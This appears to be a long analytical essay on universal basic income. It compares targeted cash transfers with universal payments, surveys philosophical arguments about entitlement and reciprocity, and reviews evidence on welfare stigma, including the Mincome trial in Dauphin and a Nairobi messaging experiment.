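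The 19 percent figure overstates the case for targeting, because most people in these countries need much less than $2.15 a day to reach the poverty line. A smaller universal payment, set separately for each country, would achieve the same goal for about $370 billion. The targeted scheme also varies payments among recipients, unlike most real programmes. If every recipient in a country got the same amount, its cost would rise by 39 percent to about $293 billion, roughly four fifths of the cost of the smaller universal payment. Payments of the usual size, around 20 percent of what poor people consume, could not reduce poverty very far, whatever the budget.

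In some of the poorest countries, such as Malawi, the universal payment would cost little more than the best targeted one, because most people there are poor. The cost gap also shrinks as the goal for reducing poverty gets more ambitious. Ending extreme poverty completely would take something close to a UBI, because no formula can identify every poor household.

These are simulations of schemes that no government has run. They assume that the money comes on top of existing programmes, and they leave out effects on local prices and growth. In the 2025 version, which covered 23 countries, even the targeted scheme would cost the average country 11 percent of its GDP.

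### Can better methods find the poor?

If better formulas could find nearly all of the poor, the choice between a targeted scheme and a UBI would matter much less. But *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that a basic proxy-means test missed about 72 percent of the poor, on average, across nine African countries, and describes the gains from machine learning as "often modest".

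Aiken and colleagues compared several ways of identifying the poorest households in a poor district of southern Bangladesh, where the charity GiveDirectly was giving about $300 each to 22,000 households. They surveyed the consumption of 5,006 households and checked what share of the poorest 21 percent each method would find. The proxy-means test found 52 percent. A machine-learning model that used 1,578 statistics from mobile phone records, such as how often people called or topped up their credit, found 32 percent. Meetings at which residents ranked their neighbours found 26 percent, not much better than the 21 percent that a random draw would find. Using a random forest, a machine-learning method, did not improve the proxy-means test. It found 48 percent, while ordinary regression found 51. The area was small and fairly uniformly poor, which makes targeting harder than it would be across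 a whole country.

But screening one more household with phone data costs almost nothing, compared with $1.25 for the proxy-means test in Bangladesh and a more typical $4 elsewhere. When Aiken and colleagues applied the same welfare function, the proxy-means test still did best in Bangladesh, with 58.5 percent of the gain that perfect information would bring, against 45.1 percent for phone data and 32.6 percent for a lottery. In Togo, where screening cost more and phone data was more accurate, phone data did slightly better than the proxy-means test, with 68.1 percent against 65.7. But the Togo figures cover only households whose phone records the researchers could match, which overstates how well phone data works. According to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed and cost-effectiveness of social protection*, roughly 15 percent of households there would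 miss out for lack of a phone.

A government can also pay everyone in the poorest places and nobody elsewhere. This is hard to cheat, and it treats neighbours alike. In the 34-country simulation, it cost 45 percent more than targeting individual households, but less than paying the whole population. Its success depends on whether the poor live in the same areas. In the Bangladeshi district, targeting by area reached only 24 percent of the poorest households.

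More accurate targeting can weaken the incentive to work. If the chance of getting the benefit falls as income rises, each extra unit of earnings is implicitly taxed by the fall in that chance times the size of the benefit. Targeting errors spread the fall over a wider range of incomes, so a precise formula can create a steeper tax than a less accurate one. When Hanna and Olken doubled the random error in their predictions, the implied tax fell for the poor and rose somewhat for the middle class.

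### Households that become poor later

Most of these comparisons check a prediction against consumption at about the same time. Real programmes pay for years based on one visit, and many households move into or out of poverty in the meantime. In *The dynamics of poverty targeting*, which uses data from Burkina Faso, the proxy-means test was better than community meetings at finding households that were poor at the time, but no better at finding those that were poor 12 and 30 months later.

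The formulas also become less accurate over time, because the link between owning a fridge and being well off changes as fridges get cheaper. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, in *Moving targets*, used national surveys from six countries to study when a government needs to update its formula. Repeating the census more often would still be fairly cheap, since Sahoo and colleagues put registration at about $1 to $3 a household. Even then, a family whose crop fails the month after the visit will wait until the next one to be reassessed. A UBI already covers that family, and this is probably its clearest practical advantage over a proxy-means test. The welfare comparison of Indonesia and Peru does not count this advantage because each survey captures a single point in time.

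### The people the formula refuses

Horizontal equity is the principle that people in the same circumstances should get the same treatment. Hanna and Olken measured it by comparing each household with others whose actual living standards were within five percentiles of its own, and counting how many got the same decision about whether they would be paid. When the inclusion error was between 30 and 40 percent, similar households got different decisions about 20 percent of the time in Peru and 30 percent in Indonesia. A UBI avoids these differences because it pays everyone. Extremely narrow schemes also have few of them, but only because almost everyone gets nothing.

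A household that loses out this way can't easily find out whether the formula, a local official or a clerical error is responsible. Governments keep the formula secret because people who know it can hide assets. In Colombia, as the formula became known, a suspicious number of households scored just under the cut-off. Many governments also change the formula's weights every few years. With a UBI, everyone knows that they are owed the money, and how much.

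Telling eligible households about a benefit can help more of it reach them. In an Indonesian experiment with subsidised rice, the central government mailed identification cards to eligible households in some villages. Households in those villages received 26 percent more of the rice, and the amount that went missing fell by 33 to 58 percent.

Community meetings are even more open, and villagers in another Indonesian experiment much preferred them to the formula. Residents in both Indonesia and Bangladesh were more likely than the formula to select widows, even when the widows consumed as much as other people. Economists who measure poverty by consumption count many of those choices as mistakes, but the neighbours may have had a different idea of who needed help.

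The welfare function counts only consumption, so it leaves all of this out. If one of two equally poor neighbours gets a benefit and the other is refused for no visible reason, the function doesn't include any resentment between them. It also assumes that a dollar does the most good for the poorest. Haushofer et al. (2022) questioned that assumption with data from a cash programme in Kenya. Sahoo and colleagues report that, in later work on the same question, the transfers raised income and consumption somewhat more among households that would otherwise have been a little less poor. That weakens the case for concentrating on the very poorest, although it doesn't justify paying the rich.

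### Where the tax office knows what people earn

The case for targeting in Indonesia and Peru rests on the fact that income tax reaches few people there. In low- and middle-income countries, personal and corporate income taxes and import duties together bring in about 42 percent of tax revenue, and consumption taxes bring in the rest. Foreign aid can make up for the missing income tax only in the poorest countries. In 2010, aid was about 1.2 times tax revenue in low-income countries, but only one-fourteenth of it in lower-middle-income countries such as Indonesia.

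Governments in rich countries can see most people's incomes, so they don't need to estimate them from signs such as the material of a roof. They can also recover the payment from better-off people through taxes, so paying everyone who isn't poor does almost no harm. In the interview for the AEA, Olken said that he and Hanna intentionally limited their analysis to developing countries. Their estimates that the best scheme would miss 58 percent of poor Indonesians and give the rest extra money are not evidence for or against a UBI in the United States.

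## What makes a payment a handout or an entitlement?

Many supporters of UBI object to making people qualify as poor, even if a government could find every poor household without error. They call a payment to everyone an entitlement and a payment to the poor a handout. Those words cover several distinctions, so a payment can be an entitlement in one way and a handout in another.

### Four meanings of "entitlement"

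An entitlement can be a legal right. If the law gives a payment to everyone who meets certain conditions, an official who refuses it to one of them breaks the law, and that person can appeal. Means-tested benefits can be legal rights too. In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, that officials could not stop a family's welfare payments without first giving the family a hearing. People who live on a charity's gifts have no such protection.

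"Entitlement" can also mean that people don't have to prove they are poor to receive a payment. Taiwan's one-off cheques were an entitlement in that sense, but nobody had a right to another one.

Sometimes a payment is a share in something the recipients already partly own. Nobody thinks a company is generous for paying its shareholders a dividend, or expects it to check whether they need the money.

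Other payments are a return for what people have contributed. Many retired Americans see Social Security, the public pension, as money they earned over a working life. Lewis and Noguchi, who argue for a UBI in the Roosevelt Institute's *An Equal Playing Field* (2025), acknowledge that this may be one reason it is much more popular than welfare. But retirees' legal claim to the money is weaker than this belief implies. Ephram Nestor paid Social Security taxes for 19 years and lost his pension when the government deported him for having once belonged to the Communist Party. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the decision, reasoning that workers have no property right in their future benefits.

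| Payment | Legal right | No proof of poverty | Share in common property | Return for contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US welfare for single mothers, before 1996 | Yes | No | No | No |
| US Social Security pension | Yes, but Congress can change it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Enra, Marshall Islands | Weak, since a committee approves the money yearly | Yes | Arguably | No |
| HudsonUP, the New York pilot | No | No | No | No |
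| UBI funded by income tax | Yes, if the law guarantees it | Yes | Disputed | No |

A UBI funded by income tax is hard to classify. Even if a parliament made it a legal right for everyone, a critic could still call it a handout, because some people would be living on other people's taxes. Defenders' two main replies are that part of the money belonged to the recipients all along, and that members of a society owe one another a secure place in it.

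### Shares in what nobody made

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Paine argued that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. He estimated that cultivation had made it ten times as valuable, and he thought the people who improved it deserved to own the improvement. But owning a ploughed field also means keeping other people off the land itself, so Paine held that every landowner owed the community a ground rent. He did not blame the owners of his day, who had inherited the system, but he thought it had dispossessed more than half the people of every nation. He wrote that "it is a right and not a charity that I am pleading for".

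Paine wanted the government to collect the rent from estates when their owners died and put it in a fund that would pay everyone fifteen pounds at the age of 21 and ten pounds a year from the age of 50. Rich people would get the money too, partly to avoid "invidious distinctions" and partly because it replaced an inheritance that was theirs as much as anyone's. Those who didn't want it could put it back in the fund.

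Some libertarians who dislike the welfare state can accept Paine's payment because it compensates people for a loss. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that no payment was necessary, because private property had created enough jobs and business opportunities to leave people without land better off. In reply, Karl Widerquist compares a homeless person in Manhattan in 1500 with one in 2000, in an essay in the anthology *Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues 2013). The person in 1500 could build a cabin, gather firewood and fish in the Hudson, while the person in 2000 was not allowed even to put up a shanty or light a fire.

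The comparison is a good answer to Nozick, but it doesn't fully justify a UBI. If the state owes compensation to people whom private property has left worse off, it owes the homeless person something and the surgeon nothing, and a guaranteed income would be enough to pay what it owes. Paying the surgeon as well makes sense only if, as Paine thought, everyone owns a share of the earth, whether or not losing it has left them worse off.

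Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher and co-founder of BIEN, developed the ownership argument into a general theory. He imagines two equally talented people, Crazy, who works hard for a high income, and Lazy, who would rather have free time. Each gets an equal plot of land, which they may trade. Suppose Lazy rents his plot to Crazy for 10, and she farms both. Van Parijs describes this as each of them receiving a grant of 10 and Crazy owing 20 for the two plots. Lazy does no work, but he isn't living on Crazy's generosity, because he gave up his land in exchange.

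Across a whole society, everyone would receive an equal share of the value of external assets, meaning land, natural resources, inherited wealth and other things people use but did not make. Those who use more than their share would pay for the extra. Van Parijs's aim is real freedom, which he defines as having the means, and not just the legal permission, to do whatever one might want. He wants the people with the least real freedom to have as much of it as possible.

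Van Parijs estimated that gifts and bequests in rich countries come to 10 to 15 percent of national income. Even if the government could take all of it without discouraging saving, it could pay each person only 10 to 15 percent of average income.

He therefore counts jobs as assets too. Employers often pay more than they need to fill a post, because well-paid staff work harder and stay longer. If a job pays 40 and an equally qualified person would do it for 30, its holder gets an extra 10 by luck. Van Parijs calls this an employment rent and wants everyone to share it. Since nobody can auction every job to find out its rent, he settles for taxing wages. Sharing job rents makes a payment people could live on conceivable, but it is also the weakest step in his argument. Brian Barry, a political philosopher who supported a subsistence-level UBI, couldn't see why people who don't intend to take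 a job should share the proceeds of a tax meant to make up for a shortage of good ones.

The Dutch philosopher Gijs van Donselaar objects to the equal shares themselves. Suppose there are four plots of land. Lazy wants to farm one and Crazy wants to farm three, so there is enough for both. Now give each of them two plots and let them trade. Lazy rents out a plot he would never have farmed, and Crazy has to pay for land she could have used for free if Lazy had not existed. Lazy gains from Crazy's presence while she loses from his, which van Donselaar calls parasitism. A defender of Van Parijs can reply that Lazy might have wanted more land, and that his share shouldn't shrink because his tastes are modest. Whether that reply works depends on whether people have a claim to options they will never use, and intuitions differ on that.

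### The inheritance of knowledge

Besides land and bequests, each generation inherits languages, science, laws and techniques that took thousands of years to develop. The philosopher Andrew Levine remarks that everyone free-rides on this inheritance all the time. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI research, guessed that people in rich countries earn at most about a fifth of their incomes and owe the rest to the productive society they happen to live in. If Simon was roughly right, the common share is far larger than Paine had in mind.

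But knowledge differs from land, because an engineer who uses calculus, unlike a farmer who fences a field, leaves just as much for everybody else. Someone who never profits from an idea has therefore lost nothing that calls for compensation, unless a patent or secrecy keeps them from using it. So a claim on the gains from knowledge needs a further premise, that nobody deserves the advantage of being well placed to profit from what earlier generations left behind. Many people accept this premise about luck and fairness, but Paine's argument about land does not need it.

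### Ferguson's rightful share and Standing's rights

In *Give a Man a Fish*, the anthropologist Ferguson (2015) bases a version of the ownership argument on how people in southern Africa talk about the cash grants they receive. Governments there pay grants to large numbers of people, including more than 30 percent of South Africans. Ferguson thinks that citizens in South Africa and Namibia are beginning to expect a share of the national wealth because the country is theirs. He calls this a "rightful share", which differs from a wage paid for work or a gift given out of kindness. People are supposed to be grateful for a gift, but they have good reason to be angry when their share arrives late or short, and South Africans often complain about the queues and the small amounts when they collect their grants.

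These grants go mainly to poor people who are old, disabled or bringing up children, so people can evidently regard even a means-tested benefit as something they are owed. *On the new politics of distribution*, a review of the book, adds that many unemployed young men received nothing, and that only further research can show whether the grants lead people to make wider claims.

Guy Standing, an economist who co-founded BIEN, focuses more on the power of officials than on the source of the money. Under his rights-not-charity principle, a policy is just if it strengthens recipients' rights and limits the discretion of those who hand out the benefit. Conditions fail this test because someone has to enforce them. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* (Howard, Balen and Widerquist, 2022) quotes his description of conditions as "paternalistic, patronising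 and contrary to human rights and freedom". Standing asks what should happen when a poor mother will be paid only if her children attend school every day, and her 12-year-old son refuses to go.

Standing's principle is a strong argument against leaving decisions to a caseworker. It is a weaker argument for paying everybody, because a means-tested benefit with published rules, automatic payment and a right of appeal could satisfy most of the principle.

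### What members owe one another

The sociologist T. H. Marshall gave the classic version of the membership argument in a 1949 lecture. He argued that Britons had won civil rights such as free speech mainly in the eighteenth century, political rights such as the vote mainly in the nineteenth, and social rights in the twentieth. Social rights ranged from a modest degree of economic security to a full share in the life and culture of the society. Together these rights gave everyone equal status as citizens, even if their incomes were unequal. Marshall's view only partly supports UBI, though, because he thought citizens also had duties, including a duty to work.

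Richard Titmuss, who studied and defended the British welfare state, explained that its founders opened health care and other services to everyone so that people could use them without a humiliating loss of status or self-respect. He also wanted extra help for groups and areas in greater need, on top of the services that everybody used. His main example was a health service, and cash may not have the same effect, because a bank transfer doesn't bring rich and poor people into contact as a shared waiting room can.

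Bill Jordan, a British scholar of social policy, made the case for cash. He observed that hardly anybody has a purely private project, since even poets need readers and marathon runners need rivals. He saw a political community as another shared project, whose members have common interests and which works only if everyone has a stake in it. In 1980s Britain, Jordan argued, a secure majority of households had a good job or a pension from one, while a minority had neither. This minority included low earners, disabled people and their carers, black people who faced discrimination, and people in depressed regions. Means tests took away most of what many of them could earn, while the majority received tax allowances worth more than basic benefits. Jordan wanted to merge the allowances and benefits into an equal payment for every citizen.

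He also thought it would help people act together in clubs, campaigns and self-help groups, which seemed to him to flourish among people who had an income without an obligation to work, such as the recently retired.

Jordan distrusts the ownership argument. He warns that if a society divides its resources into individual shares, people lose sight of their common interests, and with them the reason to look after one another. Many supporters of UBI use both arguments, and so ask citizens to think of themselves as both shareholders and fellow members of society. Those attitudes can coexist, but they lead to different choices when a government must decide whether to spend oil revenue on dividends or on schools.

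The philosopher Jonathan Wolff identified a harm that accurate targeting would not remove. In a 1998 article, *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, he considers a person who claims unemployment benefit when jobs are plentiful. A fair system pays people who can't find work and refuses people who won't look for it, so the claimant has to show that they tried and that nobody would hire them. They must prove to an official, and admit to themselves, that they lack abilities most people have, which Wolff calls "shameful revelation". Claimants have to reveal more about themselves as the system gets better at separating bad luck from bad choices.

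Wolff's argument applies most directly to tests of whether someone could work. A means test that asks only about income requires claimants to confess less, and a tax office that already knows everyone's wages could pay a negative income tax without asking anything. Catriona McKinnon, a political theorist who supports UBI on grounds of self-respect, argues that interviews, bank statements and spot checks signal to claimants that their fellow citizens don't trust them. But she concedes that a government might manage a means test without hostility, and that if people look down on the poor for being poor, a UBI wouldn't stop them. How much shame claimants feel and whether universal payments reduce it are empirical questions.

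### The objection from reciprocity

The most serious objection to calling a UBI a right is that some people would take it and give nothing back. The social theorist Jon Elster called a UBI "a recipe for the exploitation of the industrious by the lazy". He predicted that most workers would see it that way, and he thought they would be correct.

Much of the debate concerns whether surfers who choose not to work have a claim on public money. The political philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. Someone who surfs all day off Malibu has no income, so by that measure the surfer seems to be among the worst off and to have a strong claim. Rawls avoided this result by counting leisure as a good. If a standard working day is eight hours, the surfer has eight more free hours than a worker, and Rawls proposed treating those hours as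 equal in value to what the worst-off full-time workers receive. Surfers would then have to support themselves. Rawls added that a society that reasons this way must make sure that opportunities for worthwhile work are generally available.

Stuart White's version is more careful and harder to answer. Under his principle of baseline reciprocity, anyone who willingly accepts a decent minimum from social cooperation should contribute in return if they are able to. He doesn't require people to put in as much as they take out, because that would punish those with few marketable talents. The expected contribution is smaller for people with disabilities, and it doesn't have to be paid work. A substantial payment with no conditions breaks this principle, because it lets people who could contribute live on the efforts of those who do.

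White argues that reciprocity applies only to what people produce together, and nobody produced the land or the oil. He imagines five people who work together on an island for ten years, die, and leave their machines to five newcomers. A newcomer who takes an equal share of the machines without working isn't exploiting the others, since none of them made the machines either. The reciprocity objection therefore largely doesn't apply to a UBI funded by natural resources and the wealth of dead generations. But White thinks such a fund would be too small to cover basic needs. He argues that jobs are different because they exist only where people cooperate, so anyone who wants a share of their value should be willing to contribute.

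### Which replies survive?

Van Parijs replies that surfers live on their own share of society's assets, so they take nothing from anyone. He thinks people with attractive jobs, himself included, take more than their share. His argument works for a payment funded from land and old wealth, and White largely agrees with it there. For a payment funded from wages, the argument depends on the claim that jobs are common property, and Barry and White raise strong objections to that claim.

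Van Parijs and the Dutch political theorist Robert van der Veen had also told Elster that anyone who envied the idle was free to join them. Elster answered that some people would keep working only because somebody had to, wondering what would happen if everyone stopped, and that taxes might force others to work fifty hours a week instead of forty. Van der Veen replied that a UBI is sustainable only if enough people want to work, so nobody has to stay in a job to save the system. On the longer hours, he pointed out that abolishing the UBI would harm people who prefer leisure, and that Elster gave no reason for counting their interests less.

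Van der Veen's first reply seems right for a payment that a country has shown it can sustain, though no country has tried a large one. His second reply shows only that the two groups' interests conflict. Van der Veen said that his theory of justice could not settle the choice between the two systems in Elster's example. He also pointed out that a low-paid worker may work as hard as possible and still pay less in tax than the UBI is worth. That worker lives partly on other people's efforts, but hardly anyone would call them a parasite.

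Barry accepted much of the objection but still defended a UBI. He noted that a payment below subsistence creates no surfers, and that even half the standard British benefit would free millions of people from means tests. But a payment that low wouldn't let anybody leave an abusive husband or refuse a job they would take only out of desperation. A subsistence payment would let people do both, and those who took a badly paid job would still be better off for it. Barry thought these advantages were worth the cost of supporting a few surfers. He suggested half of median income as a rule of thumb for subsistence and saw no good case for a higher payment.

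A participation income, proposed by the economist Tony Atkinson, would exclude the surfers by paying only people who work, study, care for others or volunteer. McKinnon argues that in a society whose members disagree about what a good life is, officials would also have to accept poets, monks and unpaid artists as contributors, so they would have to check on everyone but would exclude very few people. Barry feared the same bureaucracy, though he thought something like a participation income might be needed to get a UBI through politically.

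This is probably the strongest reply to White, because it grants his principle and argues only that enforcing it would do more harm than good. It depends on the claims that few people would live idly on a UBI and that checking who does would be expensive and intrusive. A government might keep the cost down by accepting a signed declaration from each person, but it would then catch few of those living idly.

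Widerquist replies that the rule against eating without working already has exceptions, because people with enough land, shares or government bonds can live without working. A society that takes reciprocity seriously could tax away all the income from such assets, give each person without property a farm, make rich owners do forty hours of community service a week, or exempt everyone else from the rule as well. Widerquist regards the last option as the only practical one. He adds that if some people left the labour market, employers would have to pay the rest more, so low-paid workers might gain. He admits it is uncertain how many workers would gain more than they paid in tax.

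His complaint about double standards is convincing, but it doesn't show that a UBI is the right remedy. Someone who believes in a duty to contribute could answer the complaint about idle heirs by taxing inherited fortunes heavily while keeping the work requirement.

### Cash instead of services or ownership

Some critics of UBI on the left worry that money spent on cash payments cannot go to hospitals, childcare and housing, and that a person with $1,000 a month and no public hospital is worse off than someone with the hospital but not the money. In a chapter of *Redesigning Distribution* (Ackerman, Alstott and Van Parijs, 2003), the economist Barbara Bergmann argued that a country should build a Swedish-style welfare state before it considers a UBI. She reasoned that services guarantee that particular needs are met, and that a government would have little money left for a large cash payment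 after funding them.

Socialists also object that a UBI gives people more to spend but leaves companies in the same hands, so the owners still decide what to produce and whom to hire. If citizens are part-owners of the land or of the knowledge behind a new technology, it seems odd that their ownership gives them a monthly payment but no vote. This also raises the question of whether citizens should have a vote in the companies that develop AI.

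Both objections concern the form the share should take, not whether people have a right to one. Ownership arguments do little to settle that form, since the joint owners of a building can divide the rent, spend it on repairs or run the place together. The argument for cash is that people know their own needs better than officials do, and that money gives them something to fall back on if the state or an employer treats them badly. This is persuasive for food and clothes but much less so for surgery, which individuals can't sensibly buy out of a modest allowance. Jordan supported a UBI but thought it would not produce a just society without an equal commitment to shared local and national services. How far cash displaces services in practice depends on how much tax voters will accept.

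### What a defender has to assume

Ownership is the best ground for paying people who do nothing in return, but it leaves the amount open. White reports that Van Parijs, counting only natural resources and inherited wealth, expected the payment to range from "pathetically low" to "frankly negligible". Simon's guess about inherited knowledge would put the common share at four fifths of national income. Both estimates assume equal shares but differ in what they count as common property. Neither is based on the cost of living, so a dividend from a fund can be each citizen's rightful share and still buy only a week's groceries.

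Even if everyone agreed on the list of assets, the largest payment a country can sustain could still differ from the payment that equal shares justify. In van Donselaar's example of the farmers, if Crazy wants only two of the four plots, she has no reason to rent any of Lazy's land, so its price is zero and so is his grant. Yet a government might be able to tax Crazy a little each year and give the money to Lazy indefinitely.

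It is also unclear who the owners are. Nobody made the earth, so a child in Malawi has as good a claim to Norway's oil as a child in Oslo. Governments that pay dividends to their own citizens make the substantial assumption that natural wealth belongs to nations. Borders are less of a problem for the membership argument, because people can owe their fellow members things they don't owe to everyone. But its supporters still have to decide whether foreign residents are members.

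Basing the entitlement on membership gives a better idea of how large the payment should be. If the purpose is to let everyone live as an equal in their society, the payment has to cover ordinary food, housing and social life, and Barry's figure of half of median income is a reasonable first guess. But most of the money would have to come from taxes on wages, so a defender has to answer White's objection. The most promising answer is practical: few people would be idle, and checking on them would be too expensive and too degrading.

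Anyone who defends a basic income as a right of membership in society must explain why a well-paid surgeon should receive it. A negative income tax set to match the basic income could give poor people a legal right to the same decent minimum. Someone who owns a share of the wealth can demand a dividend however much they earn, but a member who needs nothing has no such claim. The defender must therefore argue that singling people out as poor damages their standing, and that paying everyone prevents this.

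## Does targeted aid stigmatise, and does universality remove the stigma?

The case for a UBI as a right of membership depends on two factual claims, that benefits for the poor damage recipients' standing and that a payment to everyone would not. Researchers have collected a good deal of evidence on the first, but the second is much harder to test because no government has run a UBI alongside a means-tested scheme that left people with the same incomes.

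The word "stigma" covers several harms. People may feel ashamed of needing help even if nobody else knows. Others may look down on them, or they may expect others to. Claiming may itself be humiliating because of intrusive questions, home visits or rude staff. Someone who regards a benefit as a right may feel no shame and still dread the interview. The remedies also differ, since a government can make claiming less humiliating by training staff and simplifying forms, without paying everyone.

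In *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026) measured these harms separately in four surveys of 11,164 Americans. They asked respondents whether they would be ashamed to receive a particular benefit, whether other people would think less of them, whether officials would treat them fairly, and what they themselves thought of recipients. On average, people expected more shame and contempt if they received a benefit themselves than they expressed towards others who did. That may be because few people admit to a stranger that they despise welfare recipients.

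In one of the surveys, each person read a short description of one programme and answered questions about it. Respondents attached more stigma to the means-tested programmes than to Social Security, by 0.31 to 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). This fits the claim that targeting stigmatises, but Social Security also differs from welfare in that its recipients are mostly old and many of them see the money as earned.

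The differences among the means-tested programmes were also large. Respondents expected to feel more ashamed of claiming Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the main cash welfare programme, than of using Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations, slightly more than the gap between conservatives and liberals. Both programmes have a means test, so the test alone can't explain the difference between them.

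### How economists model stigma

In 1983 the economist Robert Moffitt tried to explain why many American single mothers who qualified for welfare did not claim it. He treated stigma as a cost of claiming. In the simplest version of his model, a person with income y who could get a benefit b claims it only if

U(y + b) − φ > U(y)

Here U is the satisfaction a person gets from their income and φ is the satisfaction they lose to stigma if they claim. If U is the natural logarithm, their income is 10 and φ is 0.15, the benefit has to be more than 1.62 to be worth claiming. They will not claim a benefit of 1. They will claim a benefit of 2, but will end up only as well off as if they had received 0.33 without stigma. Stigma therefore harms the people who claim as well as those who don't, and take-up figures do not measure the harm to claimants.

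Moffitt also considered whether shame increases with each extra dollar of welfare. His estimates suggested that it doesn't, and that it comes mainly from being on welfare at all. If φ comes from the act of claiming, it should disappear under a UBI, because nobody has to decide whether to claim. But Moffitt's model doesn't explain where φ comes from.

Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate offered two explanations of welfare stigma in 1992, both based on the fact that other people can't easily tell whether a claimant is unlucky or unwilling to work.

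One explanation of stigma is that people judge each claimant by what they believe about claimants in general. Suppose that 50 people in a town of 1,000 could work but would rather not, and that all 50 claim a benefit that 100 people receive. Anyone who learns that a neighbour is on the benefit can infer a one in two chance that the neighbour is one of the 50. If 200 people receive it, the chance is one in four. If the whole town receives it, the chance is one in twenty, and getting the payment reveals nothing about the neighbour.

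Stigma can also arise when taxpayers resent supporting people who they think could support themselves, and claimants feel that resentment. A UBI may do much less to reduce this kind of stigma. In the five-person example from earlier, the person with an income of 130 pays a net 20 under both the UBI and the matching negative income tax. If that person minds paying for a neighbour with no income, a change in the accounting will help only if it stops them noticing the payment or changes how they see it.

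### Mincome in Dauphin

Mincome, a Canadian trial in the 1970s, is the closest thing to a test of a less selective payment in a rich country. Its saturation site was the town of Dauphin, Manitoba, and the surrounding countryside, home to about 12,000 people. For three years, any resident whose income fell below a limit could collect payments, whatever the reason. *More Normal than Welfare* (Calnitsky, 2016) draws on survey forms that participants filled in at the time, which had been in an archive for decades.

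Mincome was income-tested and worked like a negative income tax, so it was not a UBI. A family of four with no earnings received the equivalent of $19,500 a year in 2014 Canadian dollars, about 38 percent of the median family income. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned and reached zero at $39,000, close to the town's median household income. At least 18 percent of residents received money at some point.

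Receiving it was very different from being on welfare. People applied, reported their income each month and got their cheques, all by post. Welfare recipients normally collected their money in person, sometimes as vouchers, and dealt with caseworkers who could investigate their finances, visit without notice and decide what they deserved.

In August 1976 the organisers asked participants to fill in a questionnaire about life in the community, and 407 heads of household did. Calnitsky compared their answers with those of 40 welfare recipients and 98 people from other small Manitoba towns who received neither kind of payment.

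| | Mincome participants | Welfare recipients | People on neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would go on welfare if it raised their income | 6% | – | 5% |
| Would join Mincome | – | 70% | 42% |
| Never embarrassed around people outside the programme | 92% | 65% | – |
| Never blamed the programme for difficulties in the community | 98% | 72% | – |
| Had trouble with banks or credit | 8% | 18% | 12% |

People gave ordinary reasons for joining Mincome. Of the 322 who answered, 44 percent mentioned money or needing help, 12 percent wanted to help with the research, 8 percent had joined because somebody asked them, and 5 percent were curious. Welfare recipients never gave such casual reasons. One man wrote, "Welfare to me was accepting something for nothing", but joined Mincome because it "would be a benefit to me at some time". A woman who was asked why she wouldn't go on welfare replied that Mincome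 "seems more normal than welfare".

Calnitsky concludes that an income test doesn't have to stigmatise, and that three other things matter more. Stigma is low when a programme gives the same treatment to groups that are usually kept apart, when payment is automatic rather than decided by an official, and when the public sees the programme as morally acceptable.

Mincome did fairly well on all three. It had no special rules for people without jobs, so low-paid and unemployed workers were in the same scheme. Payments followed a formula, and one woman liked being "left alone, never harassed". The government described the scheme as a scientific test of a policy for "all Canadians", and the local newspaper mostly did the same.

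By these standards, a UBI should do better than Mincome, because it treats everyone alike and requires no application. Calnitsky accepts that a UBI and a guaranteed income can leave people with identical incomes, but argues that they differ in what they symbolise. He thinks public image matters more for a guaranteed income, because its design leaves people freer to see it as welfare or as something else.

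### How far to trust the Dauphin answers

The Mincome answers come from one optional survey of people who had already joined. Anyone who found the programme too shameful would have stayed out, and about a third of those enrolled didn't complete the form. The same people ran the survey and the programme, which may have made some participants reluctant to complain.

The welfare group was very small and differed from the Mincome group from the start. About half of the welfare households had a single parent, against 16 percent of the Mincome households, and the welfare recipients were older and less educated. To allow for this, Calnitsky also looked at Mincome participants who had recently been on welfare. They answered most questions like the other participants, but the contrast with welfare was weaker on whether they had hidden their participation from friends, workmates or shops.

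Only nine of the 116 people who explained why they would refuse welfare gave reasons that Calnitsky classified as stigma. The most common answer, from 43 people, was that they would rather work or support themselves. Some of these 43 may have been describing stigma in more flattering terms.

Perhaps the biggest problem is that Mincome was an experiment. People who were embarrassed about needing money could tell themselves and their neighbours that they were helping the government with a study. People on a permanent programme wouldn't have that excuse, though a government could present the programme as insurance against low income, as Calnitsky suggests. Since Dauphin had uniform rules, automatic payments and the flattering description together, the survey can't separate their effects either.

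### The same cash with different messages

In *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity*, Thomas, Otis and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of a programme's image alone. They gave 565 residents of two informal settlements in Nairobi the same unconditional 400 Kenyan shillings, about two days' wages, and randomly varied the recorded message that introduced the organisation behind the payment.

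According to *More Than Money* (Abraham, 2017), 189 people heard about a Poverty Alleviation Organization that wanted to "reduce financial hardship among the poor" and help them meet basic needs. Another 174 heard about an Individual Empowerment Organization that trusted people to pursue their own goals and become independent. The remaining 202 heard about a Community Empowerment Organization that believed people "know best how to support each other and grow together".

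Afterwards, participants answered questions about their confidence in their own abilities and about how others might see them for taking the money. They could then choose two short videos to watch from a set of six. Two of the six taught business skills and the other four were entertainment.

Compared with the poverty message, both empowerment messages raised people's confidence in their abilities and their expectations of moving up in the world. Only the community message significantly reduced stigma and led more people to choose the business videos. The messages did not significantly affect whether people saved some of the money at 50 percent interest over two weeks or supported the organisation, according to the early summary by Thomas, Otis and colleagues in *The Meaning of Money Matters*.

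This is good evidence that the meaning of a payment can matter even when the amount doesn't change, which is one possible answer to the puzzle of identical net incomes. But the size of the effects is uncertain. The researchers designed the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between groups, so they could easily have missed smaller ones, including an effect of the individual message on stigma. They also measured everything in one sitting, and a choice of videos is a modest kind of agency.

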